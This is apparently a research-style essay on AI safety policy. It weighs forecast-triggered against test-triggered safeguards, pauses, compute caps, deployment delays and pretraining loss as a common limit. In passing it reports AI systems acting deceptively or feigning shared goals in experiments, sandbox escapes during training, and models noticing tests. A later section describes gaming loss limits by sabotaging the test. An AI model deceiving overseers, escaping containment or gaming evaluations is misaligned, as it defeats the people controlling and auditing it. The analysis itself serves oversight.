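A company that can no longer show that its model lacks an ability has to rely on judgement. Painter expects this to happen for almost every type of risk, and suggests that companies may have to look at other signs, such as how much their own staff use the models, or at incident reports. Those signs are ambiguous too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential internal evidence but found that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about what it meant.

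Ambiguity also lets a company reinterpret a threshold once a model has reached it. A test that sounded alarming three years earlier can look too easy after a model has passed it, and the company may be right about that or may be making excuses. One proposed remedy is "retroactive" if-then commitments, under which companies would do now whatever they would have promised to do several years ago. In 2020, for example, a company might have promised to pause if an AI system behaved deceptively or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done such things in experiments, so on this view companies should pause now until safety researchers agree on what to do. Supporters add that an ambiguous result should count as crossing the threshold, since a system that looks potentially dangerous is reason enough to stop.

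The proposal is a useful check on excuses because it makes people ask what they would have said before they had anything to lose. But nobody wrote the 2020 commitments, and people who disagree today will also disagree about what they would have promised. Some of those promises would have been mistakes, since people in 2020 knew less about which abilities are dangerous. A retroactive commitment also provides no lead time, because it takes effect only after the ability has appeared. It is more useful as a reason to write down the threshold, and the evidence that would count as reaching it, while crossing it is still only a forecast.

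### What a pause does and doesn't cover

If the harm comes only from public use, waiting for tests is not necessarily dangerous. A company can keep the model on its own servers until the safeguards are ready, which turns the 12-month gap into a 12-month delay in release. The delay is expensive, but the public is no less safe than under a forecast trigger.

A rule that applies only at release doesn't protect against theft, because the weights can be stolen as soon as training ends, and partly trained versions can be stolen earlier. It doesn't cover internal use either. Thiergart and colleagues expect that as AI research becomes automated, companies will get more of a model's value from using it themselves than from selling access, so the rule would miss the most important use. A model can also cause trouble during training, as in the September escape at OpenAI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier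 Safety Frameworks* similarly criticizes a rule that halts development only once a model has passed a Critical threshold, because it allows a model with critical abilities and inadequate protection to exist before anyone detects it. The assessment calls for a credible plan to pause beforehand.

A company could close the whole gap by deleting the model or storing its weights offline, much as Karnofsky recommends for a model that its developer cannot secure. Few people expect a company to do that with a model that cost it hundreds of millions of dollars, especially if a competitor is about to release something similar. Painter thinks developers will quite likely feel pressure to cross their own thresholds because others are doing so, and attributes part of that pressure to safeguards not being ready when the abilities arrive. A company would find it much easier to keep a promise to start building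 safeguards early than a promise to stop.

One argument against forecast triggers is that a credible pause rule already makes companies look ahead. Painter reports that if-then commitments lead companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers realise that this work could one day delay a new model. A company that expected to pause would make its own forecast and start building safeguards in time, without a rule requiring it to. A forecast trigger therefore adds most at companies that outsiders doubt will pause, but outsiders also have most reason to doubt those companies' forecasts.

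### When a wider safety margin is enough

Instead of forecasting, a company could keep an observed trigger and set its alert low enough to cover the lead time. When abilities double every d months, rather than gaining a fixed number of points, the alert is

A = T / 2^(L/d)

where T is the threshold. With a threshold of 167 hours, a lead time of 12 months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the alert belongs at about 17 hours. By the trend in the example, public models passed 17 hours in early September 2026, which is exactly when the forecast trigger should have fired. So the two triggers are equivalent if growth is steady, the company knows the rate, and its tests work at the alert level as well as at the threshold.

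Each of those conditions can fail. Suppose the company set its alert at 51 hours, based on horizons doubling every seven months. Horizons now double every 3.6 months, so a model at 51 hours would be about six months from the threshold, six months less than the company needs. With a five-year lead time, the alert would have to be at about six seconds, where the test provides no information about dangerous models. Even the 17-hour alert is just above the point where METR's measurements became unreliable in May.

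The same difficulties affect published margins. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which considers a government-led project to build very powerful AI, recommends a significant buffer between the abilities the project must report and those that would trigger a pause.

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, treats AI that triples the pace of software progress, compared with 2020–23, as dangerous. To leave a margin, it recommends that companies pause when the pace has doubled unless they have strong protections, including security that a well-resourced state could not break. The warning sign is three years' worth of progress in 18 months. If the compute needed to train a given model used to halve every year, it would now fall eightfold in 18 months. Because this warning would fail if progress jumped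 suddenly, Forethought adds a second one based on whether AI can do a set of research tasks on its own. The company would make these tasks easy enough that a model that failed them could not plausibly triple the pace.

The margin between the warning level at double speed and the danger level at triple speed now looks too narrow to measure reliably or to give a company time to respond. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's assessment as finding that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing at about twice their rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The baseline and the measure differ from Forethought's, but a range that wide includes both levels, so a company could not reliably tell from it which one it had reached. And if state-proof security takes years to build, the pace would have to stay between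 double and triple for years for the company to finish it in time.

A margin has the advantage of relying on a score the model has already achieved, which is harder to dispute than a prediction and does not change when forecasters change their minds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that starting and stopping long-term work as timeline estimates shift is costly, and a forecast trigger encourages this unless the company keeps building safeguards after a forecast falls. But choosing the width of the margin requires a forecast, and a company that resets it every quarter to match the latest growth rate is already using a forecast trigger based on a simple trend line.

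A more detailed forecast can also include what the company knows about its next model, such as a plan to train with ten times the compute or a much better post-training method. The current model's score doesn't reflect this information, so a margin based on that score triggers safeguards at the same point whether the company expects a large jump or a routine update. A forecast can trigger them earlier when the company expects a large jump.

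## The case for waiting for evidence, and for limits that need no forecast

Two groups object to forecast triggers for nearly opposite reasons. One thinks a forecast is too weak a reason to make a company spend heavily or stop work, and would wait until a model demonstrates the capability. The other thinks companies in a race will evade any trigger based on what a model can do, whether it relies on tests or on forecasts, and would limit the pace of development directly.

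### Waiting for a demonstrated capability

When novices attempt a laboratory task with a model's help, researchers can publish the protocol, the transcripts and the number who succeeded, so a company can challenge specific parts of the result. Forecasts are easier to dispute because competent analysts can fit different curves to the same scores. In the earlier example, switching from METR's horizons to figures from companies' internal work moved the crossing from about 9 months away to about 28. If a regulator ordered a pause based on the first figure, a company could reasonably argue for the second.

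Even good forecasts produce false alarms. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of a model crossing a capability threshold on five unrelated occasions, the chance that at least one of the crossings doesn't happen is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. People who paid for needless safeguards may be less willing to act on the next warning, a worry that disaster-relief agencies share.

Delay is also expensive. Dean Ball, quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026), points out that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up. This is a strong argument against pausing because of a forecast, but a poor one against building safeguards because of it. In the January example, a company that built safeguards when it saw the forecast would be ready to release eight months before one that waited for the quick tests. If the forecast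 had been wrong, the company would have lost the money it spent on safeguards but no time, so even a company that cared only about revenue might have started building in January.

The political argument is harder to answer. Around the time of SB 1047, California's vetoed AI safety bill, the newsletter Transformer presented if-then commitments as a compromise between people who fear catastrophe and people who doubt it. The doubters can sign because they expect to pay for little more than testing. A forecast trigger would make them pay for safeguards because other people's estimates of the risk are higher, and many would presumably refuse to sign.

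Lawmakers can write a rule before the evidence that would trigger it arrives. Transformer warns that the law may come too late if they start only after a model crosses a threshold and then take another 24 months. It therefore asks people who want "evidence-based" policy to name the evidence that would persuade them. A successful trial with novices is an obvious candidate for evidence that would justify requiring safeguards. People who hold this view would presumably accept forecasts as well if they saw a record of capability forecasts that came true roughly on time, or a case in which test results arrived too late to prevent serious harm.

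### Forecasting catastrophe and forecasting capability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against basing policy on AI forecasts. They start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that acts on a probability must therefore be able to justify that probability. It can use past cases, as car insurers do, or a theory, as astronomers do when they combine counts of small asteroid impacts with physics. Without either, it must rely on someone's judgement, which it can defend only if that person has a good track record.

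Narayanan and Kapoor think none of the usual grounds for trusting a forecast hold for human extinction from AI. It has no precedent and no reliable theory, and estimates of the risk differ enormously. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the expert forecasters put it near zero. A forecaster's track record doesn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another gives the same answers but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better logarithmic score. With the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion.

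The same test gives a very different answer for capability forecasts. Suppose each event has a true probability of 50%, and one forecaster always says 50% while another always says 70%. The second forecaster's Brier score is worse by an average of 0.04 per event, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The first has about a 95% chance of being ahead after (1.645 × 0.2 / 0.04)², or roughly 70, independent forecasts. A company that released four models a year and forecast four thresholds for each would need more than four years to make that many, and longer if the results were correlated. That is slow but possible, and forecasts of benchmark scores would resolve much faster.

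Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They call forecasts of AI milestones "more achievable and meaningful" and agree that skill at them is evidence of future skill, but they object to the questions forecasters are asked. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, more than 1,300 people gave a combined 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96%, but only because the question defines parity by performance on graduate exams, which they think means little for policy. Capability thresholds have the same problem, whether the trigger is a forecast or an observation. "Substantial help to a novice making a weapon" is an important threshold, but people can argue for months over whether a model has reached it. A score of 80% on a biology exam is easy to check but may not matter.

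So the argument mostly does not apply to forecasts of capability, with two exceptions. First, choosing a threshold requires estimating how likely the capability is to cause harm, which is the kind of estimate Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. This objection applies just as much to if-then commitments triggered by tests. Second, they demand stronger public justification for policies that impose greater burdens, and they don't object to companies using forecasts for their own decisions. A company could therefore use a forecast trigger without contradicting them, while a law that halted training because of a forecast would need a much stronger justification.

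Narayanan and Kapoor also think governments should reject restrictions on AI development because such policies are likely to increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that this is a confident claim about something they say nobody can forecast, which seems right. Their fallback is to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Better protection against theft would pass that test, since companies have trade secrets to protect anyway, but a pause would not. They describe their objection as empirical and say it could in theory change, although they don't expect it to. More realistic tests, clear criteria for when an ability has arrived, and forecasts with published reasoning would address many of their complaints about milestones.

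### Using risk estimates without obeying them

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) take a position between the camps in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They distinguish capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which limit the probability and severity of harm. Other industries rely on risk thresholds. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing. Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds the ideal basis for deciding when AI needs more safeguards. But because harm from AI is hard to estimate, they recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk estimates to help set them.

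Suppose, using invented numbers, that regulators let a model add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. If 20 people a year seriously attempt one, each with a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without the model, the model may add at most 0.001/20, or 5 in 100,000, to each person's chance. It would cross the capability threshold if it raised that chance above 6 in 100,000. If 200 people try, the threshold falls to 1.5 in 100,000.

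Companies cannot do this calculation well on their own. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments have the intelligence on how many attackers exist and what they can do. A trial with a few hundred novices could not measure such small chances, so a company would still need to judge what level of performance on a safe substitute task corresponds to the limit. Companies also have a reason to underestimate the risk. To counter this, different assessors could estimate different steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no one assessor controls the total.

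For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions but not determine them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, a company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run deeper tests. The same approach suits capability forecasts. If a forecast gave a 60% chance that a model would cross a capability threshold, the company could have to tell its regulator and start on the safeguards that take longest to put in place, but any pause would still depend on test results.

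Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds should play a more direct role if estimates become more reliable, and they recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm to improve the estimates. The sandbox escapes of 2026 are data of this kind, though they are more relevant to loss of control than to biological weapons. Experts had similar doubts about the methods in 2024, when Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 of them about 98 statements for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025). Participants generally agreed that reliable ways of estimating risk were lacking and that companies might understate risks to stay below a threshold. The survey didn't ask whether thresholds were a good idea.

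In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, proposes that the government eventually limit the estimated risk from each AI company. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate a company's risk over a coming period, and the government would cap the weighted average, perhaps at 1% a month. The group thinks this would be the best regime if done well, but warns that companies would pressure the assessors and that a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. It would therefore start with rules that an auditor can check more mechanically.

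### Limiting the pace directly

Developers have an incentive not to declare that they have crossed a threshold while their competitors carry on, which weakens triggers based on either observed or forecast capabilities. A limit on the pace of everyone's research avoids this problem because it applies whether or not anyone has crossed a threshold.

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of AI companies' safety policies, raises another objection in a comment on David Manheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026). He doubts OpenAI's suggestion of basing common limits partly on pretraining loss, but he also thinks it is a mistake to pace AI by restricting "too-capable" models at all. While the limit holds, companies keep finding better algorithms that they can't yet use in a large model, and he expects the pacing to end suddenly if China steals them. He also says that nobody knows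 how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for research or, as a second choice, impose a delay between building a model and deploying it.

Manheim accepts that a limit on pretraining alone is insufficient, but would begin with a full stop to all training until developers agree on rules. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) respond to the point about unused progress by arguing that almost every way of slowing down stores up something. A compute cap leaves companies with chips they could switch back to research, and a deployment delay leaves them with finished models they haven't used. They think the stored progress makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress later outweighs the extra time gained beforehand.

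Suppose a limit holds for 12 months, and companies then make up the lost progress in three. The limit gives enough time to finish a 12-month security project. It helps much less with research that depends on studying the more capable models, because those models would still arrive in quick succession. Stein-Perlman's objection is therefore weaker when the limit is meant to cover a lead time. His point about resuming also applies to the compute cap he prefers, since someone has to decide when to lift it.

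*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes the most detailed cap on the share of compute spent on capabilities research. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify it as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to verify. In the paper's illustration, a company that now spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research would cut that to 19% and raise the share spent serving customers from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year.

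Because the cap limits research to a share of a company's compute, the amount of research compute it allows grows as the company buys chips. A company that cut its share from 64% to 15% while doubling its total compute every year would return to its original amount of research compute in just over two years. Larsen and Dean also admit that they cannot define capabilities research crisply, and the supplements on their website put the auditing error at about 6% even with additional measures. If that means 6% of all compute, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

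The evidence that less compute means slower progress is reasonable but incomplete. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) predicts that if compute grew half as fast, time horizons would too. In the earlier example, this would stretch the 9.5 months before the crossing to 19. Within both the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, time horizons increase with training compute roughly as the theory predicts. But overall growth would halve only if algorithms also improved more slowly, and comparing models within one family cannot test whether they would.

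### Delays between building and using a model

A deployment delay stops a company from using its newest model to do AI research for a set period after training. The AI Futures Project suggests nine months. It notes that the delay would matter most if AI were greatly speeding up research, so people who doubt that AI can improve itself quickly should expect to lose little by agreeing to it. If-then commitments appeal to sceptics for the same reason, but a deployment delay needs no test of whether a model has crossed a threshold.

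The delays that companies have discussed are much shorter. Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has committed to 14 as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such waits using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. These figures depend heavily on a speculative model, but the reason for them is simple: researchers carried on with the previous AI model, which was only slightly worse. A 14-day wait also gives a company almost no time to finish a safeguard that takes a year.

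Even a long deployment delay does not prevent theft of the finished model. A compute cap helps by making the dangerous model arrive later. This is one reason to combine the two, which elifland and romeo (2026) recommend in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* if politics allows. They expect a cap to slow progress immediately and a delay to do more over the long term.

### How much forecasting a limit still needs

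Officials can enforce a cap without predicting what the next model will be able to do, but someone has to decide when the cap starts. The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile at about the time when companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median dates for that point range from 2027 to 2030, and they disagree about whether to start the limits now. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* (2026) argues that because nobody can time a pause precisely, governments should use caps that rise over time at an adjustable rate. This makes a mistaken forecast less harmful, but officials would still need some forecast to adjust the rate.

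A cap also burdens companies from the first day, whether or not dangerous abilities ever appear, so people who want evidence first should dislike it even more than a forecast trigger. IFP finds empirical support for rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says it is less clear how much this will speed up AI and how dangerous it would be. It favours preparing now and says nobody should take a decision to slow progress lightly. Better evidence on either question could presumably change its position.

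A milder option is to attach duties to the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes that regulation apply once a developer's annual spending on AI research or compute passes a threshold, regardless of what its models can do. Such a rule could require a large developer to start slow security work years before any test or forecast pointed to danger. It would also cover big spenders whose models turned out to be harmless.

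Supporters of direct limits disagree most about competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times China's AI compute. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and so probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and resume only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence. Even then, he would go as slowly as he could without losing. Amodei, who wants to slow down without stopping, says Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely.

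## What GPT-4's predicted loss showed, and what loss has predicted since

Requiring safeguards based on a forecast makes sense only if developers can predict something useful about a model before they train it. The best-known evidence that they can comes from GPT-4, whose pretraining loss OpenAI correctly predicted from models trained with thousands of times less compute. In November 2026, OpenAI also published the losses of models it has trained since GPT-3.5, so outsiders can now compare those losses with the models' capabilities.

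### How OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss

OpenAI described its method for predicting loss in the technical report it released with GPT-4 in March 2023. A training run of that size costs too much to repeat with different settings, so the company had built its training software to behave the same way at every scale. The engineers tested this by predicting the final loss of the full run.

OpenAI's engineers measured loss on code from the company's own codebase, which was not in the training data, because a model can do well on familiar text by remembering it. They trained small models by the method planned for GPT-4 and measured each one's final loss on that code. The models behind the predictions used no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI put the gap at ten-thousandfold for the loss prediction. The engineers fitted a power law to the small models' results, leaving GPT-4 out,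 and used the curve to predict the loss at GPT-4's compute. When training ended, GPT-4's loss lay almost exactly on the curve.

OpenAI published the graph but not the constants, so an invented example has to show the arithmetic. Take the form given earlier, L(C) = L₀ + a / C^b, and let C be the share of the full run's compute, so that C = 1 for the big model. Suppose three pilot runs end like this:

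| Share of the full run's compute | Final loss |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | 1.354 |
| 1/3,200 | 1.272 |
| 1/1,000 | 1.199 |

Compute roughly triples at each step. The loss falls by 0.082 and then by 0.073, so each step removes about 89% as much as the one before. Six more steps lead to the full run, and if the pattern holds they take the loss down to 0.90. (The constants are L₀ = 0.6, a = 0.3 and b = 0.1.)

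If the middle run had ended at 1.274 instead of 1.272, the same calculation would predict a final loss of about 0.84. An error of 0.002 in one pilot run moves the forecast by 0.06 because the curve extends across a thousandfold gap. Three runs are therefore far too few, and a developer whose small models train a little less cleanly than its big ones will get a bad forecast. OpenAI's achievement was largely the engineering that made training regular enough for a curve to hold over that distance.

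The forecast also depended on using one recipe throughout. If a developer changes its data, architecture or training method between the pilot runs and the full run, the old curve no longer applies and the developer needs new pilot runs. Developers make such changes all the time. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities. A forecast made in January describes the model that January's recipe would produce. If the researchers find a better recipe in March, a forecast trigger has to require a new forecast, or the company will train a stronger model than the one it assessed.

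OpenAI kept the approach. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on the model of that name, which came out in February 2025, quotes OpenAI staff saying that the internal codebase was still their best held-out test. They joked that a model "is its monorepo loss", a monorepo being a single store for all of a company's code. They also said the GPT series had two defining features, that test loss is predictable and that lower loss brings greater intelligence in ways they found hard to pin down. A safeguard trigger based on predicted loss depends on that link between loss and intelligence.

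### From loss to solving problems

OpenAI tried to predict one real skill as well. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that work. The company registered its predictions internally before GPT-4 had finished training, using only information it had before training began. It assumed that the average of −ln(pass rate) over a group of problems follows a power law in compute:

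mean of −ln(pass rate) = α / C^k

where α and k are positive constants. Suppose a small model solves a problem 1% of the time at a ten-thousandth of the full compute, and 10% of the time at a thousandth. Then −ln(pass rate) has halved, from 4.6 to 2.3. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in compute, the pass rate will go to 32%, then 56%, then 75% for the full model. The pass rate rises quickly in the middle and slowly at the end, but the quantity behind it follows a simple curve.

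The engineers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were very accurate for the third-easiest group and almost as good for the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest.

The exclusion of the hardest problems matters more for safety than the successful predictions do. If small models never solve a problem, their pass rate is zero, ln(0) is undefined and there is nothing to fit. Many dangerous abilities are probably like this. A model with a thousandth of the planned compute will not walk a novice through making a weapon even 0.01% of the time, so the pilot runs would all score zero. The next section covers whether some other measurement on small models could predict these abilities.

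OpenAI also reported a case where extrapolating a trend failed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest that collected tasks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. One of them, Hindsight Neglect, describes a bet and its outcome, then asks whether taking the bet was the right decision. For example, someone might accept a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $5 and happen to win, but the decision was still bad. OpenAI's successive models had become worse at this task, apparently because they judged the decision by its result. Anyone extending that trend would have expected GPT-4 to be worse again, but it did far better than any of the earlier models.

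OpenAI concluded that predicting capabilities matters for safety, and said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before large training runs. It does not appear to have published such predictions for a later model, though it may have kept them internally, as it did for HumanEval. Its public warnings about biology and cybersecurity gave no numbers, so nobody can score them as precisely as the HumanEval prediction.

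### The losses OpenAI published in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI companies should use loss as a common measure of progress and as a basis for shared safety standards. He treats training a model as training a compressor. If a model gives the next token (a word or part of a word) a probability p, a program can store that token in −log₂ p bits, so better predictions make a smaller file. In his view, intelligence comes from this process, and most of what developers do afterwards harnesses it.

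overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's current test set and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

These differences look small. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gives the right token a typical probability of about 37%. At 0.91 it is 40%, at 0.76 it is 47%, and in the 0.68 to 0.70 window it is about 50%. These figures alone give no reason to expect a turning point at 50%. Pachocki is extrapolating from recent falls in loss that came with large gains, and he says he does not know what the new capabilities will be or whether OpenAI is testing for them.

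*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a harsher remark about the graph from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who pointed out that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. That seems right, at least for public predictions. We know that AI began solving open mathematics problems at about 0.76 because OpenAI built the model and saw what it could do.

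### Why the loss began to fall faster

The series covers 13 models and bends sharply. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to it for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left out an internal model that is still unreleased.

Under a standard scaling law, loss falls by less each year when compute grows at a steady rate, so such a law would not produce this bend. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and the exponent b is 0.1 (both invented). A model with a loss of 0.90 would need about 1.8 times more effective compute to improve by 0.022, and about 140 times more to improve by 0.156. No company increases its hardware 140-fold in a year, so most of the acceleration must come from something else. People have proposed several explanations.

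OpenAI may have returned to pretraining after neglecting it. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because scaling up post-training on a smaller model would bring larger gains sooner. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute. On this account, the flat years reflect OpenAI's choice about where to use its compute, and the slope of 0.022, which OpenAI has since departed from, was never a law.

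OpenAI may also have found much better pretraining methods, possibly with help from AI. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Such advances would make past curves a poor guide to next year's models, whatever caused the bend in this curve.

Some of the bend could come from the test. OpenAI measures loss on its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that newer models do better there because their training has focused more on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. He measured loss on web text, code and a miscellaneous mixture, all written after the models' training data ended, and the results hardly depended on which he used. This is evidence against Ord's explanation, though it comes from other companies' models.

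Loss per token also depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the series may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI adopted with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, each one is harder to predict and loss per token rises, which would hide some progress after GPT-4. He doubts the bend is an artefact, but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out set is small.

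Plotting loss against compute, as OpenAI did in 2023, would separate these explanations, and Raschka (2026) asks for that graph in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Outsiders cannot tell from a graph with only release dates on the horizontal axis whether OpenAI lowered loss by using more compute or by training more efficiently. They also cannot check whether the company still predicts loss as well as it did for GPT-4.

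Because of the bend, a company that can choose which years to fit can choose its trigger date. A developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months at 0.156 a year, but would take almost three years at 0.022 a year.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Anthropic's reply came on December 4, when Kaplan published the company's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He also gives examples of models with almost the same loss and very different abilities, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, sets out. Anthropic scores capability with an internal index. Epoch AI publishes a similar index of its own, which combines many benchmarks, and the two agree closely:

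| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores well below o1 and o3, which had far more reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also scored differently, at 130, 133 and 140, despite nearly equal loss.

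An analyst in 2023 with the index and OpenAI's loss figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would have had two points to draw a line through. GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 and GPT-4 scores 125.8, a gain of about 7 points for a fall of 0.08 in loss. Extending that line to o3's loss of 0.902 predicts a score of 126.5, but o3 scores 146.8. The 20-point error is more than a year of progress at the frontier, which Ivanov quotes as 16.6 points a year on this index. Two data points make a poor forecast, but better ones would not have fixed it, because o3's loss is so close to GPT-4's that any line based on loss alone gives them nearly the same score.

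Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. An observer tracking only loss would have become less concerned as capabilities were speeding up.

Ivanov makes the most careful public estimate of how much progress is not reflected in loss. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and fitted a linear model that predicts the capability score from the loss of the underlying pretrained model and the release date of the finished one (R² = 0.90). At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. So about half of the progress happened without any improvement in loss, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%.

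That result is more encouraging for forecasters than the o3 example. Loss and date together predicted capability well across models from 8 billion to a trillion parameters. But the result describes average scores on many tests, and the date stands in for everything people learned about post-training during those 18 months. The date therefore works as a predictor only while post-training improves at a similar pace. OpenAI's o1, released seven months after GPT-4o and with the same loss, scored 14 points higher, twice what Ivanov's models gained in a year.

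### Loss as a common limit

Pachocki also wants to use loss to set limits. In the passage Manheim quotes, he proposes that developers agree not to cross limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects current auditing methods to work less well as loss falls, and models to become more aware of being tested. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that he told an interviewer, "We must establish a stopping point."

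This is an if-then commitment triggered by a loss value instead of a dangerous capability. It suits his uncertainty, because someone who doesn't know which capabilities are coming can't choose between biological filters and defences against hacking, but better monitoring is useful in either case. A loss limit also accounts for more efficient algorithms, which reach a lower loss with the same compute, while a compute limit such as the EU's does not. Tenobrus, who works at METR, made this point in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces.

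Companies would first have to measure loss the same way. Manheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models have the same total loss of 900 on a passage. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its loss per token is 0.90. If the other splits it into 1,300, its loss per token is 0.69, so it appears to have entered Pachocki's window although it predicts the passage no better. Dividing by characters instead of tokens removes the problem, and OpenAI staff replied that this adjustment is easy. The test sets are a harder problem because each company uses its own private code. According to oaoage, Kaplan therefore thinks outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves but not the values.

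A company could also cheat by deliberately raising its model's loss. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks this would be easy to do while barely hurting the abilities that anyone cares about. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to every token containing a Z, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. A milder version would be enough to avoid a limit of 0.70. If a model with a loss of 0.69 gave the right token a probability of only one in 10,000 on 1% of the test, its measured loss would rise to about 0.78.

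Manheim thinks loss is harder to game than most other measures, although he accepts that a company could trivially game it by sabotaging the test. An outside assessor could make sabotage harder by testing on many kinds of fresh text, chosen after training ends. Ivanov found that losses on different datasets rise and fall together, so a model that did unusually badly on one would stand out. Assessors would need access to the pretrained model, which companies rarely release. The Rupture Brief notes that Pachocki's essay did not provide for outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post mentions evaluators embedded in the companies.

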